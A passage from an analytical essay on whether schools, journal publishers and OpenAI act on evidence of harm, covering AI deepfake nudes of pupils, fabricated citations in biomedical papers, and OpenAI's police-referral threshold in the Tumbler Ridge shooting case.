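At Sixth Ward Middle School in Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, a sheriff's deputy was involved from the first day. *13-year-old girl attacked a boy* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025) reports that at about 7 a.m. on 26 August 2025, three girls told the guidance counsellor that nude images were going round. The principal, Danielle Coriell, questioned pupils, but none took responsibility. The deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing, because the pupils were using Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after someone views them. Coriell checked again at 2 p.m. and there were still no pictures.

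About 15 minutes later, one of the girls boarded the school bus and saw a boy showing the images to a friend. She hit him and urged others to join in. The district moved to expel her for 89 school days. The sheriff's office charged one boy on the day of her disciplinary hearing, three weeks after the fight, and another in December. Each faced ten counts of unlawfully spreading AI-generated images. The office did not charge the girl. The school board let her return on 7 November, after she had missed more than ten weeks at her school.

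At the hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the boy's phone. Coriell answered that "kids lie a lot". The superintendent, Jarod Martin, said the district had followed all its reporting protocols and the public had heard a "one-sided story". The district said privacy law prevented it from discussing whether it had punished the boys. Doubt was reasonable that morning, but by the time the district expelled the girl, bus video had shown at least half a dozen pupils passing the images around. Martin argued that a person can be both a victim and a perpetrator. That may justify some punishment for the fight, but it does not justify the failure to find the images before the fight happened.

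These cases suggest that a prompt report helps only if the police then look for evidence in the right place.

| School or district | Delay before police knew | How police searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | At least six months | Discord's records | 347 images and videos |
| Council Rock | Five days, by parents' account | Subpoena to Snapchat | Images and a second boy |
| Radnor | None, by the district's account | Boy's phone, but no subpoena | No images |
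| Lafourche Parish | None | Public search of social media on the first day | Nothing that day |

Radnor's police found that the boy had deleted the app, and parents say the police did not subpoena its maker or any social media company. Council Rock's police started later but found more because they sought evidence from Snapchat. Four cases are too few to estimate how much delay matters, and parents in Council Rock fear that the five-day delay gave boys time to delete evidence. Still, a law that only requires schools to report would not have changed much at Radnor or in Lafourche Parish.

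Families can also sue a school that does too little. A mother whose daughter attended Calabasas High School is suing the Las Virgenes district in California over what she describes as seven months of inaction. According to PetaPixel's *California School District Faces Lawsuit After Student Shares AI Nude Photos*, she alleges that another girl secretly filmed her daughter in the shower, used AI to put the daughter's face on nude bodies and shared the results. The district had not replied to a broadcaster's request for comment, so only the family's side is public. The lawsuit came nearly two years after the events, too late to stop the images from spreading, though it may bring compensation and make other districts more careful.

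### How prepared schools are

Public Source cites a nationwide study in which 45 per cent of principals said in 2025 that their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. That figure includes policies on any use of AI, so the share with a procedure for sexual images is probably lower. Lafourche Parish had some guidance on AI, but it mainly concerned schoolwork, and its lessons on cyberbullying dated from 2018.

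The people who must report often get little help either. Leslie Slingsby, who runs Mission Kids, a centre for abused children near Philadelphia, told Public Source that none of Pennsylvania's approved courses for mandated reporters yet covered explicit deepfakes. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer for parents in both Lancaster and Council Rock, has pressed schools to train their staff and says that "by and large they refuse". He is in dispute with schools, so he will tend to see the worst of them. But if Slingsby is right, even a willing school could have put its staff through an approved course without teaching them about explicit deepfakes.

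### The Take It Down Act

Federal law also puts a duty on the platforms where such images spread. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The criminal ban took effect immediately, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

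This duty is narrower than a mandated reporter's. The platform has to act only when the victim, or someone on the victim's behalf, asks it to and gives enough information to locate the image. The girls in Lancaster could not have asked for the removal of pictures in a private Discord chat that they did not know existed. In Louisiana, 48 hours would have been too long, because about seven hours passed between the first complaint and the fight on the bus. The rule works better for images that stay on a public site for weeks. Even there, a cropped or edited version is not an identical copy, so the victim may have to find it and ask again.

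The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. On the day the rule took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and Snapchat, to remind them of the deadline. The next day it warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn photos of clothed people into nudes, because they appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. These warnings described potential violations and were not formal findings. Companies that do not comply could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

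In September the FTC published further advice for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December it had apparently not announced any lawsuit or fine under the removal rule. Six months is not long for a federal investigation, and some platforms may have complied because of the letters. Without figures on requests and removals, the public cannot tell whether the rule is working or the agency is being slow.

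Prosecutors have been quicker to use the criminal part. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) describes a flurry of federal cases that cite the Act, but says they raise serious questions. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the department also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women. These cases target the people who publish images, whereas the removal rule is meant for companies that leave them up.

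The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, calls the promise of removal within 48 hours "unrealistic". It objects that the Act has no safeguards against false requests, leaves some platforms out, and gives victims no right to sue if the FTC does nothing. Platforms have reasons to ignore requests. When one does, the victim can complain to the FTC, but the agency has limited time and does not have to act.

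### Objections

Reporting duties can produce too many reports. State senator James Malone, who helped to shape the Senate's bill, wanted staff to report "all incidents of children sharing intimate or sexually explicit images of other children" (Malone, 2025). Read literally, that includes two 16-year-olds who willingly send each other photos. Reporting them may do more harm than good, and pupils who know that teachers must report such cases may stop confiding in them.

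Too many reports could also cause urgent ones to be missed. Hollingsworth (2026), in *AP report*, cites figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the national clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. The centre received reports of 4,700 AI-generated images in 2023 and 440,000 in the first half of 2025. Most reports to the centre come from technology companies, so schools would add little to the total. Local police would probably face the greater strain, and the Radnor case shows how much depends on the effort they put into a single report.

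Supporters can reply that the effort of checking a report is small compared with the harm of missing a real case. A narrower law would also help. It could require reports of images made or shared without the subject's consent and leave staff some discretion over the rest. But a teacher would then have to judge consent, which brings back some of the guesswork that Rivera wanted to remove.

A second objection is that the duty will give children criminal records. The offences the Lancaster boys admitted would have been felonies if adults had committed them. Mission Kids wants the reporting law to cover AI-made material, partly so that the state can keep offenders out of jobs with children, and its Senate testimony described this as closing a loophole (Mission Kids, 2025). The argument is persuasive for an adult who makes such images, but less so for a 13-year-old who may not understand how serious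 the offence is. Slingsby suspects that teenagers know it is illegal to share real nude photos of classmates, but may not know that sharing fakes is illegal too.

However, a duty to report doesn't oblige anyone to prosecute. Police and prosecutors can choose a warning or a lesser charge, as they did in Radnor, and juvenile court hearings are usually private. Children may be most at risk of a heavy punishment when their schools wait, because the delay gives them more time to add to the offence. The Louisiana girl's expulsion also shows that a school that handles a matter itself may not be lenient and may punish the wrong child.

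Schools are partly right when they say they have little power over what pupils do at home. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), a Pennsylvania case, the US Supreme Court limited schools' power to punish pupils for what they say off campus, though it left room for schools to deal with serious bullying and harassment. Radnor's principal told a family that the school had no authority over pupils' phones and that only the police could have one searched. Parents say that staff repeatedly told them "this is off campus" and said to file their own complaints under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education.

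But the limits on a school's power are a reason to report, since the police can search phones that a school can't. They also don't excuse a school from dealing with what happens in its own corridors, where the girls had to face classmates who had heard about the videos. Home and school were also hard to separate at Radnor. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* quotes messages in which the boy told his friends that his parents had taken his phone and that he was writing from a device the school had issued.

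The hardest objection to answer is that a school can ignore a duty to report much as it ignored the original evidence. A prosecutor charging a teacher must show that the failure to report was wilful, and the teacher can often say truthfully that the law was confusing or that nobody had seen a picture. Pennsylvania's new law makes it harder to claim confusion, but teachers will still be able to say that nobody had seen a picture whenever the images are on an app that deletes them.

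Prosecutors also need to find out that a school failed to report. In Lancaster they found out because parents went to the police. Pennsylvania could check more systematically, because the attorney general's office already handles the tips that go to schools and the Department of Human Services receives the ChildLine reports. If officials compared the two sets of records, they could see how many tips about AI images led to a report and how many days each school took to make one.

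## Does strong evidence bring action? Scientific journals

Scientific journals allow a fairly clean test of whether institutions act when the evidence leaves little doubt. Outsiders can read a published paper, unlike a student's essay, and if they suspect a reference is invented, they can search for its title in a few minutes. Editors can already attach a correction to a paper or retract it. A retracted paper normally stays online with a notice warning readers not to rely on it.

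### An audit of 97 million references

Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing, was using an AI tool to polish a paper when the tool added a citation to a study that did not exist. The citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Topaz and four colleagues then built software to look for such references in other people's work. The medical journal The Lancet published their results as a letter in May 2026.

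The team used papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an online archive of biomedical research. They checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 of them, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Retraction Watch's report on the same audit, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), gives 4,406, probably because someone swapped two digits. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the 2,810 papers.

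*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, explains how the software worked. Each reference it checked had an identifier, a number that should lead to the cited paper's record in a database. The software fetched that record and measured how closely it matched the reference. If the two differed, filters removed likely false alarms, and the software then searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed the reference as an error if it found the cited paper under another identifier, and as fabricated only if none of the four databases had it.

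The filters matter because about a quarter of the references in medical journals contain a mistake. The audited papers had 51 references each on average, so a typical one might have a dozen with a misspelt name or a wrong year. A cruder check would have flagged many careless but honest authors.

The software's precision was 91 per cent. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 references it called fabricated were not. These errors make little difference to the finding about inaction. Even if each one cleared a whole paper, the roughly 45 papers on which publishers had acted would be less than 2 per cent of those left. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too few details of its methods, although the team had validated the software on 500 records.

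Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fake references the software missed, and that it left out the more than 28 million references without a PubMed identifier. A Retraction Watch reader found more than 300 suspicious articles with a much simpler search, for references that listed both "Doe J" and "Smith J", two common placeholder names, as authors. One of the articles, in a materials science journal outside the audit's scope, had at least nine references that the reader judged to be fake.

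The audit also could not determine where the fake references came from. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first popular chatbots would have come out. But paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may also have become more active. In 2025, one surgical journal published 11 papers that had the same two core authors and a total of 15 fabricated references. So a fake reference is very strong evidence that something is wrong with a paper, but weaker evidence that its authors misused AI.

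### Had anyone told the publishers?

The 98.4 per cent implies an action rate of 1.6 per cent of detected papers, which may differ from the rate for papers reported to publishers. There is no sign that anyone had told the publishers about most of these papers before the team counted them. To find out whether a publisher had acted, the team used Retraction Watch's database of retractions and other sources, and did not report the papers itself and track the response.

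Many publishers had also had little time to act. If the archive grew at a steady pace, about three-quarters of the 2,810 papers came out in 2025 or early 2026. That leaves about 700 from 2023 and 2024, all more than a year old at the time of the audit. Even if all 45 actions concerned these older papers, publishers had acted on only about 6 per cent of them.

The audit is therefore stronger evidence that publishers did not look for fake references than that they ignored ones they knew about. Checking references is not hard. Topaz told ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) that "The barrier is institutional, not technological", since the software essentially checks whether a paper exists. Publishers that never ran such a check may have preferred not to know, as in McGoey's "strategic ignorance". A more innocent explanation for the early part of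 the period is that few publishers would have thought it worth building a system to catch a problem found in only one paper in 2,828. That explanation is much weaker at one in 277, a figure every large medical publisher has had reason to know since May 2026.

### Chatbot phrases and silent corrections

Some papers contain even plainer evidence. Their authors pasted in a chatbot's answer without removing its remark that it was an AI language model, or copied the label of ChatGPT's "Regenerate response" button along with the text. When one public collection of papers with apparent chatbot text held 500 examples, journals had acted on only 15 of them, or 3 per cent. They had retracted six, formally corrected five and altered five without notice. One paper was altered without notice and later formally corrected, so it counts in both groups. The collection has since grown to 768, and journals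 have still corrected only a tiny minority.

Journals that published a formal notice typically did so about three and a half months after the paper appeared, so slow procedures do not explain the other journals' inaction well. Some editors may not have known about the evidence, since a paper can be put on a public list without anyone complaining to the journal.

The corrections often fell short too. Only one of the five formal ones made the paper comply with the publisher's policy on declaring AI use. In another case, the journal mentioned the AI in a separate notice but left the chatbot's words in the paper. A stray button label can be a sign of a more serious problem, even if an editor regards it as a trivial slip. After a reader noticed "regenerate response" in the reference list of a paper on blended learning, the journal PLOS One re-examined the whole list, found that 18 of the 76 references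 did not appear to exist, and retracted the paper.

*The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) re-examined papers that readers had criticised online and found 131 with "stealth corrections", changes that journals had made without a notice. Not all of these cases involved AI. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* (2024), 76 came from a single cancer journal, which did not reply to questions. The large publisher MDPI said it broadly agreed with the researchers and had changed its correction process to make updates more transparent.

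A silent correction improves a paper's text but removes the evidence of misuse. Readers who relied on the old version do not learn that it changed, and there is no record of the first incident if the author does it again. Silent corrections also distort measures of inaction, because anyone searching for notices will conclude that the journal did nothing. Aquarius said the scale of the practice is unclear because detecting a change requires copies of the paper from before and after.

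### Disclosure rules that few authors follow

Most journals let authors use AI for writing if they disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI and two allowed it without disclosure. The researchers found no policy at the other 1,529, so about 70 per cent had one.

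He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in more than 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount rose steeply from 2023, and its growth did not differ significantly between journals with a policy and those without one. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 to see whether authors disclosed their use of AI. Only 76, about one in 1,000, mentioned AI writing help in the methods section or acknowledgments. The rate had risen to 0.43 per cent by early 2025, but He and Bu estimate that AI use was then about 40 times as common as disclosure. About 70 per cent of all the journals had an AI policy, and two-thirds of the 76 papers came from those journals. If journals with and without a policy publish similar numbers of papers, authors in journals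 with a policy do not seem to disclose much more often than authors elsewhere.

These results don't prove that the policies have no effect. He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to influence papers submitted months earlier. Nearly 800 more journals began to require disclosure between January and October 2025. A few journals collect the declaration in a cover letter or an online form, so a search of the published paper would miss it. The method also cannot distinguish authors who used AI to tidy up the grammar from those who used it to write the paper.

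This evidence is about a group, much like the exam scores at Brown, so an editor cannot fairly use it against a particular author. But the journal could ask every author on the submission form which AI tools they had used, and print the answers. An author who wanted to hide their use of AI would then have to lie, whereas now they need only say nothing.

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* reports He and Bu's suggestion that authors may keep quiet about using AI because they fear stricter scrutiny, biased reviewers or damage to their reputation. The admissions officers who marked down essays they believed to be AI-written give some support to that fear. The rule puts honest authors at a disadvantage, because disclosing carries this risk and authors who say nothing are very unlikely to face any consequences.

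### What publishers say in their defence

Taylor & Francis, a British academic publisher, told Retraction Watch that it was investing in technology and specialist staff to catch problematic citations. It returns manuscripts with such citations to the author, and usually rejects a manuscript if they make up more than a small proportion of its references or affect its overall integrity. PLOS, a non-profit publisher, said it was considering a system to screen references across all its journals. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage did not reply, but The Lancet's embargo had given them little time.

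Renee Hoch, who is in charge of publication ethics at PLOS, added that a fabricated reference is not automatically misconduct. Misconduct involves intent, and it is up to the author's university to decide whether there was any. This is a reasonable point. Topaz, who nearly published a fake reference, believes that many of the authors in the audit made honest mistakes, and 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fake references.

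But a journal does not need to establish intent before it corrects a paper. It can state that a reference does not exist, which is true whether the author lied, trusted a chatbot or bought the manuscript. Similarly, a university that voids an exam only has to show that the marks are unreliable. Hoch's argument is a good reason not to call an author dishonest, but it does not justify leaving a fake reference in place.

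Experts disagree about how strong the remedy should be. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that a journal should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because its authors accepted responsibility for the whole paper. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the remedy should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees and would correct a paper with one or two incidental fakes but retract one whose conclusions depend on them. In Topaz's most extreme example, 18 of a paper's 30 references appeared to be fake.

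This disagreement could explain why a journal corrects a paper instead of retracting it, but not why a journal does neither. The audit counted 246 papers with three or more fabricated references, and these at least seem to call for a closer look under either view.

The work looks manageable for the world's biomedical publishers as a whole. If an editor needs ten hours per paper to contact the authors, check the references and publish a notice, the 2,810 papers would take 28,100 hours, or about 16 people working full-time for a year. But an individual editor who spends those ten hours gets no new paper and perhaps an angry author, and readers will probably never notice if the editor does nothing. This fits the cost threshold, under which even a little work is enough to stop someone if it outweighs their own share of the harm.

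Publishers seem most willing to screen new manuscripts. Topaz's team recommends this too. It is sensible because an author can fix or withdraw a paper before anybody has relied on it, and software can check references far faster than reviewers can. But screening does nothing about papers already in print. Some of the fake references in the audit have since appeared in other papers and in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. The team therefore wants publishers to check the papers they have already published and correct or retract those whose conclusions are compromised.

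Screening could also backfire if a publisher returns a manuscript with its fake references marked, because a dishonest author can replace them with real ones they have not read and resubmit it. The published paper then looks sound, and nobody outside the journal knows it had fake references. Mohammad Hosseini, a research integrity expert at Northwestern University, already considers real but inaccurate or biased AI citations the "bigger and more important problem", since no one can yet detect them well. A publisher could reduce the risk by treating a fake reference as a reason to examine the whole manuscript, as PLOS One did with the button label.

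Some reviewers have started acting on their own. One Retraction Watch reader reported seeing hallucinated references almost every week while reviewing papers, and keeping a private blacklist of authors and journals because some editors "do not seem to care". An author on such a list gets no chance to explain, like a student whose lecturer quietly marks down a suspect essay.

### Five papers with fake references

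In a few cases a publisher certainly knew about the fake references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese article whose title roughly means "Whose fault?", describes three that ended in retraction. One was a commentary on the ageing brain in the American journal PNAS. Its two authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The two had also used AI to make a figure, against the journal's rules.

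Another paper, on birth rates in Hong Kong, appeared in a Springer Nature journal. Its senior author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, asked the journal to retract it and stepped down as associate dean. The university said it would deal with the first author, a doctoral student, under its disciplinary rules. The third paper, in the Journal of Medical Ethics, was by an American secondary school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also mentioned evidence of manipulated peer review in its notice but would not give details.

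In the remaining two cases, editors were among the authors. In May 2026 the Journal of Further and Higher Education published an editorial by its coeditors about attacks on academic freedom. The editorial contained several fake references. By early September the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). In November, Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reported that the editors could not explain how the references had got there and that the publisher had retracted the editorial.

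The DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences has taken longer. In November 2025 it published a paper that criticised PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research, as open to misuse. PubPeer's users soon pointed out that five of the paper's references did not seem to exist. One fake reference credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he had not written. The paper's last author is the journal's editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) covered the case that month. The journal still had not updated the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

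| Where the paper appeared | Published | Outcome | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Population and Development Studies | October 2025 | Retracted, December 2025 | 2 months |
| Journal of Further and Higher Education | May 2026 | Retracted by 19 November 2026 | About 6 months |
| Journal of Medical Ethics | September 2025 | Retracted, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| PNAS | September 2025 | Retracted, July 2026 | 9 months |
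| DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences | November 2025 | Not updated by 4 November 2026 | Almost 12 months |

These cases attracted attention, so they are not typical of the thousands that no one has written about, but they do suggest what helps. The quickest retraction came when the senior author asked for it, which spared the journal a dispute. Publicity alone was not enough in the case of the fake reference crediting Oransky, which probably drew more bad publicity than most. A conflict of interest among the editors need not stop the process. Taylor & Francis dealt with its own editors' paper within about six months, without waiting for proof of intent. It was apparently enough that the references were fake and the authors could not account for them.

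Action depends on somebody noticing the misuse, often a volunteer with little to gain. A librarian discovered that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist. Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an ecologist could find no record of a study cited in a book on restoring biodiversity. Wiley, the publisher, is investigating, but the ecologist asked to remain anonymous for fear that the chapter's authors would retaliate. Some editors voluntarily do extra work. The editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a professor, to tell her that a hallucinated citation had used her name. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) presents this as unusual.

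### Acting on many papers at once

A few institutions have moved beyond single cases. 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* family of journals uses automated tools to check references, and that a spokesperson said the journals had not found a fake one in any paper they had published. If that is right, screening can work, although those journals are rich and publish far fewer papers than the largest open-access ones. Topaz says that the fake references are concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. In the audit, one publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. Topaz has declined to name it, saying that comparisons would mislead unless they accounted for how much each publisher puts out and of what kind. Withholding the name is fair to the publishers, but it also protects the worst of them from embarrassment.

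Large-scale retractions do happen. An item in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) refers to more than 200 Korean papers retracted over AI use, over four times the number on which the Lancet audit found any action. In a larger case, not known to involve AI, the journal Heliyon retracted more than 650 papers around the time of an internal audit, after which the data company Clarivate lifted a hold it had placed on the journal, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Clarivate runs Web of Science, an index that many universities consult when they judge their researchers' work. A journal removed from the index can expect fewer submissions and therefore less income from publication fees.

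Clarivate's hold may not have caused the retractions, but there are clear reasons why this kind of pressure would work where a reader's complaint does not. A complaint about one fake reference gives the editor a small task and no penalty for neglecting it. An indexing company can make the journal's whole business depend on cleaning up. It also doesn't need to decide which authors were dishonest, only whether the journal is reliable enough to list.

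Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, can put pressure on authors directly. The best known, arXiv, has introduced sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Acting is simpler for a server than for a journal because the server has not peer reviewed the paper, so it does not have to admit that its own editors and reviewers missed something.

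## When should an AI company call the police? The Tumbler Ridge case

An AI company that reads a user's violent chats has to guess what the user will do next. In June 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to make this guess about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI banned her account but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

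### From the ban to the shooting

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. According to the letter, OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account because she had broken the rules, but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

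After the shooting, The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen staff had debated whether to alert the police.

She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company says it discovered the second account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

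On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured. She was 18, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI told Canadian police about the earlier ban and gave them the second account. In the spring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the first account.

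The lawsuits make stronger claims than either OpenAI or the newspaper. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the chats a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September complaints blame Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

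If the claim is true, the case resembles the one in the Daily Nous letter, in which administrators overruled the official whose job was to judge the evidence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon says that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations plays no part in such decisions. As Bond quotes it, the denial doesn't address whether an investigator recommended a referral. Internal messages might show whether one did, if the lawsuits get far enough. No court has yet tested the allegations.

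### Credible but not imminent

A referral threshold is the level of risk at which an institution passes a case to the police or another authority. OpenAI's threshold is an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. A risk is imminent if the harm may come soon, and credible if the user may mean it. The company seems to have looked for a target, a means and a time, since O'Leary writes that it has made its criteria "more flexible" for users who do not discuss these things in a chat.

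All three are sensible things to look for. Someone who names a school, has a rifle and has picked a date is more worrying than someone who asks for a violent story. But a person planning an attack doesn't need to tell a chatbot where or when it will happen. The police can also visit the home or talk to the family and find out things that a chat doesn't reveal.

The requirement that harm be imminent is harder to defend in this case. Even if a reviewer in June 2025 had foreseen the shooting exactly, the account might still have failed the test because the shooting was eight months away. A strict rule about timing excludes the earliest warnings, which give the police the most time to act. The requirement could also explain how the plaintiffs and OpenAI might both be right about the review, since the investigators may have found the threat credible while the company found that it was not imminent.

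The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar problem in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man facing trial for assaulting a prostitute told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kidnap and kill other prostitutes in Vancouver. The court allowed the psychiatrist to break legal confidentiality. It considered whether the danger was clear, serious and imminent, but said that a threat could be urgent without a particular date, and that it was enough to threaten an identifiable group without naming a victim. The ruling permits disclosure but does not require it.

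OpenAI has moved in that direction. According to O'Leary, mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and under the new criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police if it discovered that account today. This amounts to admitting the old rule was too strict, but not that anyone misapplied it. The letter also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive the flagging software should be.

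O'Leary says that OpenAI began to refine its criteria with experts "several months" before the letter, which would be before the shooting. It is not clear when the new criteria took effect. If staff were already using them by the end of 2025, they could have applied them to accounts the company had recently banned for violence, and might have found Van Rootselaar's. O'Leary does not mention such a review in the letter. A company that changes its threshold can reopen old cases with fairly little work, since somebody has already read the chats.

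If a company bans a user without telling the police, it may also lose track of that user. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT under an account that nobody at OpenAI had connected with her. According to OpenAI, she wrote after some updates in autumn 2025 that she disliked the new version and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. Neither a ban nor a refusal protects anyone from a user who moves to a competitor, but police who know about a person can follow up no matter which chatbot that person uses.

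### Twelve thousand wrongful referrals

A lower threshold means the police will hear about more people who were never going to hurt anyone. How many more depends on figures that nobody outside the companies knows, so the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 100 of whom will carry out an attack in the coming year. Its software flags 80 of the 100, along with one in 100,000 of the other users. If the company sent every flag to the police, it would make 12,000 wrongful referrals and 80 right ones. Only about one referral in 150 would concern a real attacker, even though the software is rarely wrong about any given user. The cause is the low base rate of attackers. Detectors that flag honest students have the same problem, but attackers are far rarer than students who cheat.

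Human review changes the result a great deal. If staff spend half an hour on each of the 12,080 flags, they need about 6,000 hours, or three or four people working full-time for a year. Suppose they clear 99 per cent of the harmless users and refer 90 per cent of the attackers. The police then receive referrals for 72 attackers and 120 harmless users. Now suppose the company requires a target, a means and a time before it refers anyone. Reviewers clear 99.9 per cent of the harmless users, but only a quarter of the attackers have said enough to meet the test.

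| What the company refers | Attackers referred | Others referred | Referrals that are right | Flagged attackers not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 80 | 12,000 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Flags that pass a flexible review | 72 | 120 | 37.5% | 8 |
| Flags that pass a strict review | 20 | 12 | 62.5% | 60 |

The strict review looks best if the company cares most about being right when it calls the police. But under the flexible review, it would report 52 more attackers and 108 more harmless people, or about two for each additional attacker. Rejecting the flexible review would mean judging a wrongful referral to be at least about half as bad as failing to report an attacker. Then dropping human review altogether would add only eight more attackers but 11,880 more wrongful referrals, or nearly 1,500 for each attacker. These figures support a more flexible review but not automatic reporting.

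They also assume that reviewers are very good. A reviewer sees only text, and the chats of novelists, gamers and people with unwanted violent thoughts may look much like an attacker's. If the flexible reviewers cleared 90 per cent of harmless users instead of 99, they would refer 1,200 harmless users along with the 72 attackers, and fewer than 6 per cent of the people referred would be attackers. Police who receive so many mistaken referrals may stop taking referrals seriously.

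There seem to be no public figures on how many users AI companies refer to the police over threats of violence. O'Leary promised work on transparency about OpenAI's reporting but didn't say how many referrals it had made. A company could publish yearly totals of flags, reviews and referrals without identifying any user, and police could say how many referrals they found worth pursuing. These figures would replace most of the invented numbers in the table, but not the number of attackers the software misses.

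OpenAI said in court papers that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company offers these figures as a defence of the chatbot, but they also raise a question about its review system, because a refusal is an automatic reply that does not necessarily bring the account to anyone's attention. The totals do not show how many refusals came before the ban or how many concerned violence. But OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting, so no refusal there can have led staff to identify her before then.

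### The privacy case against reporting

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public or even tell a friend. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, objected in March to using Canada's planned online harms law to make AI companies report users. An earlier version of the law deliberately exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content. Those safeguards were a response to criticism that an even earlier proposal would encourage companies to monitor their users and report them quickly to the police. Geist argues that extending the law to private chats would remove the safeguards.

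As with schools, a large enough penalty for staying silent could make companies report whenever they are in doubt. An Epoch Times article argues similarly about Canada's new bill, which combines unclear obligations with penalties of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. A report may bring armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis. Under a repressive government, police could use the same channel to find critics.

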